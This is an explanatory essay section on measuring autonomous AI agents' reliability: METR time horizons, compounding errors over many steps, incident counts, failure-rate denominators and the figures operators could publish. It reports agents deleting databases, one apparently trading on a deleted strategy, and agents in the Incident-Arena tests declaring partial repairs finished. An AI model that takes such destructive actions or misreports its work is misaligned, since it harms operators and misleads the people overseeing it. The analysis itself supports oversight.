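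### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete, called its time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about tenfold in a year.

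The 27 hours measure the difficulty of a task, by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model would complete in half its attempts. They don't measure how long the model can run unattended, and it may finish much sooner than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and times the successful attempts. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

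The growth rate of METR's time horizon is more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That would put the newest figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

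The tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, are also tidier than most work because they come with clear instructions and answers that can be checked automatically. METR's latest update added some tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An engineer's decision about whether an odd measurement matters is closer to these judgement tasks than to a fixed test.

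AI companies have begun to publish results from their own daily work, and the success rates are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded in 79 per cent of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. The 79 per cent figure is more relevant here because watching a training run is close to what monitoring agents do. An agent that got about a fifth of its checks wrong would still need human supervision.

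*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with companies' internal figures, both at 80 per cent reliability. For the same models, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The figures imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The true gap may be smaller, because the benchmark estimates are extrapolated from general capability scores and real requests can include tasks that nobody could complete. But even a gap a quarter of that size would matter to a company using benchmark results to decide what an agent may do alone.

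### Why half the time is not enough

A 50 per cent success rate is useful when failures do little harm. If an agent writes a program that fails its tests, the developer has lost some time and money and can try again. On a live system, a wrong action usually does more harm than a right one does good. Suppose a correct repair shortens an outage by 10 minutes and a wrong one lengthens it by five hours. The agent then has to be right 300 times out of 310, or about 97 per cent of the time, to avoid adding to total downtime.

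METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The shape of METR's curve allows a rough estimate. If a model's 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, the curve puts its 99 per cent horizon at about one two-hundredth of the 50 per cent horizon. For a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 27 hours, that is about 8 minutes.

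That number is only an illustration, because the curve may have the wrong shape for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the AI as 30-minute ones. If that also holds for newer models, giving an agent 2-minute jobs instead of 30-minute ones may not make it much more reliable.

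METR's score also doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. An agent that reports being stuck gets the same score as one that deletes the database. This difference can matter more to an operator than the success rate, because the first failure takes up some of an engineer's time while the second can destroy the company's data.

In its February study, Anthropic concluded that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It compared METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own finding that only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, though it acknowledged that the two numbers are not directly comparable. That conclusion may be true of coding, where Anthropic's staff needed to intervene less often as the success rate on their hardest tasks rose. It doesn't follow for live operations, because a 50 per cent success rate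 in a test without consequences is no evidence that an agent can safely act alone.

### Errors over many steps

Long jobs need very high reliability at each step. Suppose each step has a 99 per cent chance of success, regardless of how the other steps go, and one failed step ruins the job. The chance of completing 100 steps is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
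|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The first row helps to explain why so many of the teams that Pan and colleagues surveyed stop their agents within ten steps. But real agents rarely meet these assumptions. With an average error rate of 1 per cent per step, the share of 100-step jobs completed without error could be anywhere from zero to 99 per cent, depending on how the errors are spread across jobs. It is zero if every job contains exactly one error, and 99 per cent if one job in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the rest have no errors.

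Checks can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of steps wrong, and ordinary code examines each step, catches 90 per cent of the errors and makes the agent try again. If the second attempt is as reliable as the first, only about one step in a thousand remains wrong, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. The check has to come before the action takes effect, because a mistaken trade, for example, may be impossible to reverse.

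Retries help less than this suggests when an agent keeps making the same mistake. METR reports that, on tasks close to its 50 per cent horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the overall success rate is 50 per cent on the first attempt. Three attempts raise it to 62.5 per cent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 67 per cent. If every attempt at every task had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, three attempts would raise the rate to 87.5 per cent.

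Something also has to detect when an attempt has failed, and the agent itself is often a poor judge. In the Incident-Arena tests, agents declared most of their partial repairs finished. A check that the agent can't influence, such as whether customers' requests are succeeding, is much more useful.

Agents can also recover from errors, as one did after the failed restart in Google's demonstration. But one error can lead to others. An outdated note probably kept one DXAP agent trading on a deleted strategy. Multiplying a step's success rate by itself can therefore give an estimate that is far too low or far too high, so an operator needs to measure how often agents complete whole jobs on its own systems.

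### Counting failures

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data-security software, including a product called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if companies worry about their agents, though that doesn't make the count wrong. The count would be too high if it included several reports of the same event, or cases like the Swedish television one, which may not have involved an agent. It also leaves out harm caused by prompt injection, which requires an attacker, so it doesn't cover all damage by agents.

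Readers can't learn anything about these choices from the headline total of 188. The total is reasonable evidence that unprompted damage goes beyond a few famous deletions, but it can't be used to estimate how often such damage happens.

The AI Incident Database shows its entries in more detail. Its record of the Cost Explorer outage links to five reports of the same incident: three news stories based on the Financial Times article, a blog post, and Amazon's denial. A count of failures has to group such reports, because counting each one separately would turn a single disputed failure into five.

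The database can also undercount. It groups incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first one reported, so a hundred similar deletions by one product could appear under a single incident number. This suits a catalogue of kinds of failure but makes the total a poor measure of frequency. Counts for recent months will usually be too low as well, because entries can be added long after the event. Editors created the Cost Explorer entry in April 2026, almost four months after the outage.

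Some of its classifications are doubtful. The record lists AWS Cost Explorer as one of the AI systems involved, although it was the service that failed. An automated classifier marked AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes. A researcher who searched the database for failures caused by AI would find the case, but the label would not show that the cause was contested.

Both collections depend on what becomes public. A journalist is more likely to write about a 13-hour outage at Amazon than about a small company that lost an afternoon's work, and the small company has little reason to announce the loss. Near misses are even less likely to appear, because people outside a company rarely hear that a permission check blocked a deletion or that an engineer rejected a dangerous plan. Yet near misses are probably far more common than disasters, so tracking them would reveal a growing problem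 sooner. Companies already log many of them as rejected orders and failed commands.

### The missing denominator

Even a perfect list of failures would not give a failure rate, because that also requires the number of times agents could have failed. Take Cyera's 188 cases and two invented totals for the same period:

| Total actions by agents (hypothetical) | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 188 | 1 in about 53,000 |
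| 10 billion | 188 | 1 in about 53 million |

The second rate is a thousand times lower, although the incidents are the same. The larger total is plausible. Agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day in September, and at that pace this one broker would reach 10 billion uses in about 11 months. But most of those uses were probably requests for information, which can't lose money by themselves. If only one in a thousand of 10 billion actions could change anything, the relevant total is 10 million again, so the failure rate can depend heavily on which actions are counted.

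Unreported cases have the opposite effect. If only one damaging case in a hundred becomes public, both rates in the table should be a hundred times higher. Trends in reported failures can also mislead. If reported failures rise fivefold while the use of agents rises tenfold, the rate of reported failures has halved.

### Comparison with people

An agent's error rate is most informative when compared with that of the person or program it replaces, but few companies seem to make that comparison. Only 39 per cent of the teams surveyed by Pan and colleagues compared their agent with existing software or human work, and another 26 per cent said they had no meaningful baseline. Among the teams that evaluated alternatives, 83 per cent preferred the agent, but they were judging agents they had built themselves and may value speed more than accuracy.

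The available comparisons between models and people disagree. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation tasks. People also fail at these tasks, and ErnestScribbler calculates that accounting for their failed attempts would raise METR's horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. It would therefore be unfair to compare a model's 50 per cent success rate with an assumed human rate of 100 per cent.

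Human administrators were far ahead of the best automated system on database repairs in DBA-Bench, the reverse of the coding test result. Newer models may have narrowed that gap. The most likely explanation for the difference is that a coding test rewards finding a correct answer, while a safe repair also requires leaving everything else unchanged.

No good public study compares the rates at which agents and engineers take wrong actions when doing the same work in live operations. Human mistakes go unreported too, and engineers usually get the harder cases, so comparing raw totals would be misleading. Google could avoid this problem by randomly assigning minor incidents to agents or engineers.

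### What operators would need to publish

Outsiders could judge much of what is now unknown if they had five figures, broken down by type of action and by whether a person approved it.

| Figure | What it should include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Actions taken | Orders placed, restarts, deletions; lookups counted separately | Gives the denominator |
| Wrong actions | Those that broke an instruction or made things worse, even if nobody complained | Gives the error rate |
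| Severity | Money lost, minutes of outage, customers affected | Stops one disaster from counting the same as one needless restart |
| Reversals | How many errors were undone, how fully and how quickly | Shows how much harm was lasting |
| Human interventions | Rejected proposals, interruptions and emergency stops | Shows how much the result depends on people |

The number of interventions is the easiest of these measures to misread, since a fall could mean either that the agent has improved or that its supervisors have stopped paying attention. The only way to tell which is to count the agent's wrong actions over the same period.

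Wrong actions are the hardest to count because many go unnoticed, so a company's unaudited error count mostly reflects how closely it checked. Suppose a company reports that its agents took 2 million actions without approval and that staff recorded 400 errors, a rate of 0.02 per cent. Experts then examine a random sample of 1,000 of those actions and find two errors, which suggests about 4,000 in all, ten times the reported number. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 500 to 14,000, but even the low end is above the 400 reported.
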